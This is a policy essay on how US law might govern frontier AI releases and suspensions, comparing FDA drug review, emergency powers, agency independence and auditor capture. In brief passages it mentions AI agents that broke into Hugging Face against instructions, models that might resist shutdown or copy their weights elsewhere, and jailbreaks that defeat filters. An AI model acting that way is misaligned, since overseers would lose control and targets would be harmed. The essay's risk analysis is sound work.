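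The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, stressed in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that much of the FDA's influence comes from controlling entry to the market. It also asked what proof of benefit would mean for AI. A release agency could probably do without such proof, because a programmer soon finds out whether a model's code runs, whereas a patient who recovers cannot tell whether the drug was responsible. Letting customers judge usefulness would make reviews much shorter than those for drugs.

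Proving that a drug doesn't cause a particular harm is harder than proving that it works, but a regulator can require companies to show that any added risk is below a limit. The FDA did this for new diabetes drugs in 2008, after a dispute about heart attacks among people taking one such drug. If trials could not rule out an 80% increase in serious heart problems, the company needed more evidence before approval. If they ruled out 80% but not 30%, the drug could go on sale, generally with a further trial afterwards. Companies spent heavily on these trials, and in 2020 the FDA proposed a less demanding approach. An AI agency could likewise set one limit that a developer must meet before release and a tighter one for the months that follow.

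The FDA's procedure is therefore easier to borrow than its standard of evidence. An AI regulator could agree on tests in writing, quickly check that an application is complete, decide by a set date and explain its decision in a letter. But the FDA's standard calls for "adequate and well-controlled" studies, which would not work for cyberattacks by real attackers.

### Review clocks and missed deadlines

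Rasser proposes that a new agency review each model for 30 days before release, have a third party validate the results, and put its findings in writing. That would be faster than a drug review, but the agency could meet the deadline only if it had enough reviewers.

Suppose five laboratories each submit four models a year, and the agency has one team that needs 30 days to review each model. The team can finish about 12 of the 20. If unreviewed models stay off the market, eight are still waiting at the end of the year, and the last of them will wait about eight more months. If developers may launch when the deadline passes, those eight reach the public without a finished review. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in OpenAI's blueprint, where CAISI's capacity determines how much the review can achieve.

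Rasser would also make restrictions lapse when officials miss their deadlines. That pushes the agency to decide on time, but it gives developers a reason to answer questions slowly. The clock should therefore stop while the agency waits for a developer's evidence. Kelsey's case shows that officials can also stop the clock to delay a decision, so the statute should allow only one check that an application is complete and limit it to perhaps five working days.

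The default could also differ by kind of release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could offer Heron as a hosted service but not publish its weights, because officials could still restrict a hosted service later. The agency might take one 30-day extension if it publicly gave a reason. This would not fully protect the public or developers, because a hosted model can do harm in its first week and a company that gives its weights away would still be waiting for a decision.

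Jayapal's framework would create the deadline problem in Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and every charter would need approval again after ten years. A legislature can easily fail to hold a vote for reasons unrelated to the company. Unless the eventual bill includes a fallback for a missed vote, a safe company might lose its right to operate.

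Models also change during a review. When a drug company sends the FDA a major amendment, the agency can extend its target date by three months. An AI agency could restart the review period if a developer retrains the model, but keep the original deadline if the developer only strengthens a filter.

### Outcomes between approval and refusal

An agency that can only approve or refuse will sometimes have only bad options. Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the problem, so that a narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, while a model that gives attackers moderately more help might be released under conditions.

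The July FRONTIER text allows similar flexibility, but only in an emergency order, which requires at least a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. An order can apply to particular users, uses or channels of access, and it can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. A release agency would need the same range of remedies for findings well short of an imminent catastrophe. The following scheme is an illustration:

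| Outcome | Finding that would justify it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Release with monitoring** | The model is below the threshold, but new tools or cheaper computing could carry it over | Evidence of misuse, or a new test result |
| **Hosted access, no published weights** | The model has the restricted ability, or tests cannot settle whether it does, and its safeguards meet the standard for the public | A clear result below the threshold, or equally capable weights already in circulation |
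| **Access for vetted users** | The model has the ability, its safeguards fall short of the public standard, and screened users can put it to defensive use | Better safeguards |
| **Refusal** | Choosing the users would not control the danger | Evidence that the developer has fixed the fault |

Heron would get hosted access if its filters passed. Fable 5's June release fits the same row, and Mythos 5's fits the row below. If the agency had decided after the Amazon paper that Fable 5 no longer met the public standard, it could have moved the model down one row and kept it available to vetted users.

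Vetting users keeps a dangerous model away from people who would abuse it, but it does little if the model itself acts against instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI, which would pass any user screening. The agency should refuse a model with that kind of fault, or one whose weights the developer cannot protect from theft. If it only suspects that a model acts against instructions, it should order more tests in a contained setting before refusing.

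Conditional approval can also be too easy to grant. An official who is reluctant to refuse may approve a model that should not be on sale, require monitoring, and then have nobody to read the reports. Each condition should specify what the developer must measure, how often it must report, and what result would move the model to another row.

### Delay and its cost

Delaying a release hurts people who would have used the model well. It can also hurt security, because defenders use the same hacking ability as attackers to find and repair flaws. The security argument against delay is strongest when attackers already have a comparable tool, since withholding the model then leaves defenders without an ability that attackers have. It is weaker when the model is well ahead of anything attackers can get.

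Officials also have an incentive to delay. Everyone will know who approved a model that helps to shut down a hospital, but if officials delay a model that would have found the hospital's weak point, the people who suffer will probably never connect the harm to the delay.

Drug approval offers some evidence about the size of this loss. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated that the 1962 law cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making them better on average. But the number had begun to fall before 1962, and many of the drugs lost may not have worked. A government review of about 3,440 products approved under the earlier law found that some 1,050 lacked evidence of effectiveness. Both findings concern the requirement to prove effectiveness, which an AI law could leave out.

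The best way to help defenders is to give them early access during the review, as vetted organisations had with GPT-5.6. A published list of eligible groups, such as hospitals, software maintainers and power companies, would let small defenders apply. Ordinary users would benefit only if the review were short.

### The advantage to large developers

A review costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose it costs $10 million in staff, testing and legal advice. That adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. Waiting is also worse for a newcomer. A company that spends $20 million a month and has no other product loses that amount each month it waits, while an established developer keeps selling its last model.

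Limiting the law to frontier models exempts most small companies, but not a newcomer about to challenge the leaders. The agency could run the tests at its own expense and base its fees on revenue. The FDA, for instance, waives its application fee for a small company's first drug. Requiring approval has not stopped small biotechnology companies from discovering new medicines, though many sell or license them to a large company that can pay for the trials. If AI review is costly, small laboratories could similarly keep inventing while the largest companies own the results.

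Some business leaders, as well as the industry's safety critics, support a power to block releases. Lau and colleagues report that a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Businesses that buy AI services have different interests from companies that sell models, and may accept some delay in exchange for fewer dangerous products.

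### Foreign and open models

President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and a driver of the American stock market, according to AP. Schiff, whose bill would require approval, also told the October conference that oversight should not weaken the country's ability to compete with China, MeriTalk reported. They disagree about how much a review would hurt the United States in that competition, and what benefits it would bring.

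Rasser argues that American models already cost more than capable Chinese ones, and that each unpredictable interruption pushes customers and governments towards Chinese suppliers. He objects mainly to the unpredictability, so he can still want a review agency, because customers can plan around a 30-day review with a known end. A long or open-ended review would push them towards Chinese suppliers even if its rules were public.

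The harder objection is that a refusal may achieve little, because someone else will soon publish a model with the same abilities. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Suppose an American developer has a frontier model ready on 1 January and the agency refuses it after a 30-day review. With a three-month lag, an open model with similar abilities would appear around 1 April, two months after the refusal. With a seven-month lag, it would appear around 1 August, six months after. If the review took 90 days and the lag were three months, the open model would appear at about the time of the decision.

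The actual delay could be longer or shorter. These lags describe general ability, and an open model that matches a closed one on common benchmarks may still do worse at a long network attack. Some developers of open models train on the outputs of closed ones, so withholding a model from the public could slow them down. A foreign developer could also stop publishing its weights, which would keep the ability out of most attackers' hands for longer. But if a rival already sells a hosted model that is nearly as good, refusing the new one withholds even less ability from the public.

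In two to six months, software companies can repair many flaws if vetted defenders can use the model to search for them. That is far too little time to develop and distribute a new vaccine, so a refusal based on biological risk would achieve less unless open models lag further behind in that field. The agency should have to explain what it expects people to do with the time.

A permanent refusal would eventually bar American users from a hosted service while anyone could download an equivalent model. Each refusal should therefore expire after about 90 days unless the agency tests the model against the open-weight models then available and finds that it still adds a serious danger. If the agency refused a model because it acts against instructions, the availability of similar open-weight models should not be enough to release it, because a second uncontrollable model adds its own risk.

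## Suspending a model already in use

Suspending a model takes away a service that customers may have built into their work, whereas most people have never used a new model that an agency refuses. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 when Commerce's June order led Anthropic to shut it down. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the claim may be exaggerated, but a hospital that had relied on a model for a year could make it more convincingly.

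Officials also have weaker evidence in an emergency than in a pre-release review. When they review an unreleased model, they can order more tests while it stays off the market. In an emergency, they may have only one unchecked report, and people could die while they wait for confirmation. According to Rasser, the June order followed a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive took findings by the company's researchers to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, so officials had good reason to want an independent check.

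An emergency power to suspend a model is mainly useful for hosted models. Published weights can't be recalled, so if they turn out to be dangerous, officials would do better to warn likely targets and help them repair their systems.

### The legal dispute over the June order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce cited two legal authorities for its order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order covered every foreign person in the world, and the law firm calls that scope unprecedented under these authorities.

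It is also disputed whether using a hosted model involves an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the model stays on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export office said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the office power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the office lacks that power now. The bill is only modest evidence of this, since legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

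The government could answer that the model's output crosses the border even if the model does not. If Fable 5 writes attack code for someone abroad, that person receives something export law might control. This argument could support a limit on attack code, but it would hardly justify cutting off a Canadian programmer building legal software.

Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. It argued that no export classification covers access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also argued the order went beyond both the 2018 act and the law on emergency economic powers. Rasser adds that Legion relied on the emergency powers law's exemption for informational materials and on the major questions doctrine.

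No judge ruled on these arguments. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer with no ruling against the first one.

Short suspension orders will often end before a court can rule on them. Federal courts can sometimes still decide such a case if the same party is likely to face another order, but a statute could make this easier by expressly allowing a ruling after an order ends. The statute should also let customers sue, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

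### The "imminent hazard" power over drugs

The 1962 drug law lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The company gets prompt notice and a fast hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate the decision to the FDA.

Secretary Joseph Califano used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a build-up of lactic acid in the blood, which killed about half the patients who developed it. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended withdrawing the drug in October 1976, and a consumer group petitioned for its suspension on 22 April 1977. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May, but these could have taken six to twelve months. FDA staff estimated that phenformin would kill between four and 60 patients a month in the meantime.

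Califano ordered the suspension on 25 July. He considered how severe and likely the harm would be while ordinary proceedings ran, and whether the FDA would probably withdraw the drug eventually. He also considered the danger to patients of losing it suddenly and whether a milder measure would work. He gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments and arranged a limited supply for the few who needed to stay on it.

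Seven doctors and six patients sued, and Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) denied them a preliminary injunction. The judge rejected their argument that an imminent hazard must be a crisis. He borrowed a test from pesticide cases, under which a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish. He also held that a power to suspend immediately included a power to phase the drug out.

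Even this emergency procedure was slow. The order came 94 days after the petition, and general sales did not have to end for another 90 days. At the staff's estimated death rate, 24 to 360 people would have died in those six months if use of the drug had stayed constant.

Phenformin appears to be the only drug that a secretary has suspended this way. In 1984 Secretary Margaret Heckler declined to suspend phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug linked to fatal blood disorders, and asked for new label warnings instead. According to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone-Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, she compared its death rate with phenformin's and found it below the range that had been unacceptable in 1977.

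Corcoran's test was not especially strict, although the power's rare use suggests a very high bar in practice. A cabinet secretary has to take personal responsibility for the order, and companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. The threat of suspension may contribute to some of those withdrawals, so the number of formal orders may understate the power's effect. It also doesn't show how many drugs stayed on sale too long.

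An AI statute could use Corcoran's test. If the agency can complete an ordinary review of a released model in 30 days, an emergency order would need evidence that serious harm is likely within those 30 days. A slower agency would have to rely on emergency orders more often.

Another part of the ruling is harder to apply to AI. Corcoran held that Califano could act against phenformin first even if other drugs were equally dangerous. Withdrawing a drug protects the patients who would have taken it, but suspending a misused model prevents little harm if attackers can easily switch to a substitute, so an agency should first check whether they can.

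### The proposed emergency powers

The table compares six proposals. The entries for the FRONTIER Act come from the July text, and those for the SAFE AI Act come from its sponsors and from Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | What justifies an order | Who decides | Timing | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rasser** | A credible, acute threat | A new review agency | A 72-hour review, then a temporary order; a written determination within 30 days | Independent validation; the order lapses if officials miss a deadline; courts |
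| **Atlantic Council** | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Commerce's export office, acting on a CAISI finding | Expires after 30 days unless renewed with new evidence | Report to committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Foreseeable, imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours | The judge rules before the suspension |
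| **FRONTIER Act** | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | Hearing; federal court |
| **SAFE AI Act** | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | Power begins almost immediately after enactment | Depend on the final text |
| **California** | Imminent catastrophic harm or a serious risk of losing control, if the company is not acting | State officials | Immediate; ends when the danger has passed | Court can pause the order; investigation afterwards |

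On the public evidence, the Atlantic Council's requirement of "ongoing" harm would have ruled out the June order, since officials had disclosed no attack that used the Amazon technique. It would also stop officials from acting on a confirmed flaw until it had harmed someone. Corcoran's test would avoid this by also covering serious harm that is likely to occur before the ordinary review ends.

Anthropic's October draft would require a judge to rule before a model is suspended, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that this would apply even to a model's development and internal use. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. If an evaluator took the full 72 hours, Commerce took two days to prepare its case and the judge took one day to rule, the model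 would stay in use for six days. Federal judges can sometimes issue a temporary order within hours, and a statute should make clear that Commerce may ask for one.

A judge would also protect a developer from political retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and a senior official had called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser thinks an outside observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity contributed to the June order. A judge would have asked Commerce for the technical details that its letter to Anthropic left out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who favours federal rules on auditing, calling Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

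The SAFE draft's emergency power would start roughly 18 months before most of its other provisions. During that time, officials might have no published standards and too few trained evaluators. Dangerous models could appear before the standards do, which is a good reason to start the power early. But if the power does start early, Congress should put the trigger and the required evidence in the statute, and limit early orders to a few days unless a judge extends them.

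### California's recommendations

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required one. Newsom presented the agencies' report, dated 16 November, on 18 November. It recommends letting the state shut a model down immediately. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

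CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would step in only when the company refuses to contain the system. This gives a developer a good reason to act first. The eventual bill would have to define what counts as acting, because a company could announce an investigation and leave the model running.

Developers would also have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, says that an independent evaluator would check each company's plan. The company would have to test how a shutdown could fail, for example if the model resisted it or copied its weights elsewhere, or if outsiders got hold of the controls. The plan should also cover partial shutdowns, so that officials have the option of suspending one function or one group of customers instead of the whole model.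 In June, Anthropic could not cut off foreign users alone.

The recommendations need legislation, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin says a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect as soon as it is signed, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

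Wiblin expects companies to argue that an immediate shutdown violates due process, which usually requires a hearing before the government takes something away, but courts make an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let a city seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. Corcoran likewise found that the drug law allowed suspension before a hearing. California's proposal would probably fit this exception if courts could review an order quickly, though shutting down a service with millions of users is a much larger step than destroying poultry.

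### One report under two designs

Suppose Heron, the model from the approval example, is on sale as a hosted service. At 4 pm on a Friday, a rival company tells officials that a new jailbreak makes Heron write working attacks on hospital record systems. Heron's developer cannot reproduce the result and keeps the model running.

If the report is right, criminals start using the same jailbreak 20 hours later. If it is wrong, the developer proves after 40 hours that the rival tested a special account with the filters switched off. In this scenario, California's officials find the report convincing and order a shutdown at hour 8, while Rasser's agency uses its full 72 hours.

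| Hours after the report | California's design | Rasser's design |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Officials question both companies | The 72-hour review begins |
| 8 | Officials order an immediate shutdown | Heron stays available |
| 20 | If the report is right, criminals find Heron switched off | If the report is right, attacks begin |
| 40 | If the report is wrong, the developer sends its proof to officials | If the report is wrong, the review ends without an order |
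| 48 | If the report was wrong, officials lift the order | If the report is right, attacks continue |
| 76 | If the report is right, Heron stays off until the developer fixes the flaw | If the report is right, the agency issues a temporary order |

If the report were false, California would shut Heron down for 40 hours needlessly. If a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, they would lose about $33 million. If the report were true, Rasser's agency would leave criminals with a working tool for 56 hours. If the attacks did $200 million of damage a day, the loss would be about $467 million, though a review that confirmed the flaw early would reduce it.

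On these assumptions, the immediate order is better if the report has more than about a 7.5% chance of being right. This figure allows for the longer outage that an early order causes when the danger is real. An order that cost users only $2 million a day would be worth issuing at a probability below 1%, if it stopped the attacks equally well. Officials can therefore justify a narrow order on much weaker evidence than they would need for a full shutdown.

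A narrow order may be hard to design. A jailbreak defeats the filter that recognises hacking requests, so ordering the developer to block such requests could achieve nothing. Officials might have to switch off all of Heron's programming functions for unvetted users, which would disrupt more legitimate work but leave its other uses unaffected. A statute could let them do this immediately, for up to 72 hours, while an independent team tries to reproduce the flaw. They could order a full shutdown only if the team confirmed the flaw or the model was acting outside its developer's control.

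## Independence, staff and outside testers

An agency with 72 hours to check a jailbreak needs engineers who can reproduce it and superiors who will accept their findings. Enforcing published standards requires both too. Suppose a law restricts models that complete a listed attack in at least half their attempts, and a new version of Heron succeeds in 70%. The White House could tell the agency to approve it anyway because the developer is an ally. The developer could hire friendly testers who report 45%. Or honest testers could miss the ability because they lack the skill or computing power to draw it out.

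These failures need different remedies. Protecting the agency's head from the president doesn't stop staff from favoring a developer they hope to work for soon, and independence doesn't help people who can't run the test.

### CAISI's budget, staff and powers

An American regulator would most likely grow out of CAISI. The office gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story also calls the office "tiny" and says people have been leaving. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and no computing. At the token price assumed earlier, running one long hacking test 200 times would cost about $100,000, so ten tests of that size on each of 20 models a year would cost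 $20 million, twice CAISI's budget.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, has a budget of roughly $950 million and nearly 3,000 staff for fewer than 100 power reactors and other nuclear sites. It can inspect a plant, fine the operator and order a shutdown. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). It cannot require a developer to submit a model, punish a refusal or stop a release.

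The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and its cyber director (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

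Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the office's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention. Both could happen, since even a better-funded office would find it awkward to publish a bad result about a company whose chief executive had just signed an accord with the president.

A bill from Obernolte would give the office a statutory basis and authorise funding for it. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill, and the office's existence would be better protected than its independence.

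### Removal after Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting the president fire them only for cause, such as neglect of duty, but that protection has mostly gone. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without alleging misconduct, and one of them sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the FTC's for-cause protection was unconstitutional.

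The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. It counted three of the FTC's functions as executive: writing binding rules, deciding in-house cases against companies, and suing on behalf of the government. A release regulator would write rules or issue orders against developers, so the decision would almost certainly apply to it. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history, which no AI agency shares.

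The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not say whether Congress may still limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior appointee. Recent cases had recognised such protection only for officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. The head of a testing laboratory might qualify, but the under secretary in the July FRONTIER text, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, probably wouldn't, because that official would write national rules.

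The other possibility is a body that only investigates and informs. The Court repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and gathering information for Congress. Congress could therefore put a testing office in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be fired by the president. The testing office would measure Heron and publish the 70% result, and Commerce would decide how to respond. The president could overrule the testers but could not easily hide the finding.

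Getting access to models for testing is difficult because forcing a company to hand one over looks like executive power. The statute would therefore have to directly require developers to provide their models, and leave enforcement to the Justice Department. A president who disliked the testing could then tell the department not to enforce the requirement.

The majority made a reasonable case for presidential control, arguing that voters should know whom to blame when officials misuse power and that agencies insulated from the president tend to end up serving Congress. An elected person should answer for a decision to stop a product with hundreds of millions of users. But voters can hold a president responsible only if they can see what he decided and why, and the June settlement with Anthropic showed them little of either.

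### What fixed terms, funding and written reasons can do

Rasser wants to build the regulator around CAISI and protect it with fixed terms for its leaders, protected appropriations and mandatory written findings. He wrote this a few weeks after the *Slaughter* decision, which weakens fixed terms more than the other two protections.

A fixed term is still lawful, but it now sets only the latest date on which an official leaves. The Court cited with approval James Madison's 1789 proposal for a comptroller who would serve a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". A fixed term still has some value because a new president has to fire the official openly and get the Senate to confirm a successor. An acting head can run the agency in the meantime, so the statute should say who may fill that role, preferably a career deputy.

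Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal. It already requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for dismissing inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving either. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. After *Slaughter*, it is doubtful whether even a notice requirement binds a president.

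Taking a regulator's funding out of the yearly spending bills protects it from a hostile Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, however, the bureau's acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. A hostile agency head can still cut off funding in this way unless the statute makes the payment automatic and reserves a minimum for testing.

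Fees on developers could also fund the regulator. The nuclear commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and they cannot withhold payment when they dislike a decision. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run the system for registering them.

A requirement to give written reasons is probably the most durable protection. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and judges enforce them. In 2019 the Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived. If Commerce refused a model that had passed every published test, its developer would have a strong case.

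The protection is weaker when the agency approves a model that scored above the line. If Commerce approved the 70% version of Heron, few people could sue, because someone who might suffer a cyberattack has not yet suffered an injury that a court will recognise. The statute should therefore require the agency to send Congress the test result and its reasons whenever it approves such a model.

### A Commerce office, a commission or a FINRA-style body

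The three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. This arrangement would be quick to set up and would put one person clearly in charge. But the department also promotes American exports, so its secretary would be judging products he wants sold abroad. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

A separate commission spreads the decision among several people. The president can now probably fire any of them, but Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote. Suppose a commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act. The president's party could not act without a vote from outside the party. If the president fired the two minority members, the remaining three could not act.

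The effect of that paralysis depends on whether the law requires approval before release. Under a law like MONITOR, which does, the agency could not approve any model, even a safe one. Under a law that allows release unless the agency objects, a president who opposed regulation could, with two dismissals, stop the agency from blocking any model. A supermajority rule therefore protects the public only when the law requires approval.

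In July 2026 the administration was considering the third form, a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that examines and disciplines American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the AI regulator would also report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it.

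Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan three days earlier. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. The White House Accord in September instead left the companies to supervise themselves.

A FINRA-style body could pay engineers more than a government office can, and the president would not appoint its staff. Its weakness is that the companies it regulates could influence it. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares its funding with that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.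 FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but the article warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire interests of their own.

The paper, two of whose authors held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST, proposes that money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards and that developers pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

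The law also bars a private body from having the last word on who can do business, though the body may help a government agency. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI version of FINRA would need the same review before it blocked a model, and the SEC has no particular knowledge of AI.

| | Office in Commerce | Separate commission | FINRA-style body |
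|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can dismiss its leaders** | The president or Commerce Secretary | The president | Mainly its own board |
| **Usual funding** | Yearly appropriation | Yearly appropriation or fees | Industry fees |
| **Who sets the standards** | Officials | Commissioners, by vote | The board, with SEC approval |
| **Most likely failure** | The secretary overrules the testers | Dismissals leave it unable to act | Companies soften the tests |

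### Who employs the testers

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because a few companies care intensely about each rule while the public barely notices. It can happen without bribes, because officials may rely on a company for information, spend their days with its staff, or hope for a job there.

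Rasser answers that the system without an agency is already captured. In June, officials acted on one company's unverified claims about another's product. He is right that companies have plenty of influence if the government does nothing. But an agency could make matters worse by giving a government endorsement to a test that favors companies.

The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see models long before launch. The companies would not choose or pay them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly places at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It limits how long they may stay at one site, because people who work in one place for years start to adopt its assumptions. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reviewers were told that bank examiners could begin to show signs of capture within three weeks of arriving.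 Rotating the AI evaluators and having someone else review their reports would help reduce this risk.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on IVOs, the licensed private assessors. The July FRONTIER text includes some good protections. An IVO must show that it is independent of the industry and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The IVO also decides how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum, and must disclose any limits on its access. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

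That last rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless assessor could keep its licence for years. Losing a client would harm it much sooner. If four developers are large enough to need an IVO and two IVOs share them equally, an IVO that loses one client loses half of that business.

Anthropic's October draft would have developers pay the evaluators. The July FRONTIER text also lets developers pay the auditors for its yearly compliance audit, provided that neither holds a financial interest in the other and the payment doesn't depend on the result. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and neither limit would stop that.

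The best evidence on this point comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

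An AI statute could copy this almost exactly. Developers would pay into a fund, the agency would assign the IVO at random, and government testers would repeat part of the work. Random assignment is harder with only two or three qualified IVOs, and measuring a model is less routine than measuring smoke. Paying IVOs from a central fund would still remove the worst incentive.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

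The FAA has let people outside the agency do some of its certification work since the early days of commercial flight. For a long time it mostly appointed individual engineers. From 2009 it let Boeing run its own certification unit under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Boeing selected and managed the unit's employees, who checked on the FAA's behalf that designs met federal rules. The unit eventually had about 1,500 employees, while the FAA office that oversaw the company had around 45.

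The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, based on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. By November of that year the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit, up from 28 of 87 at the start.

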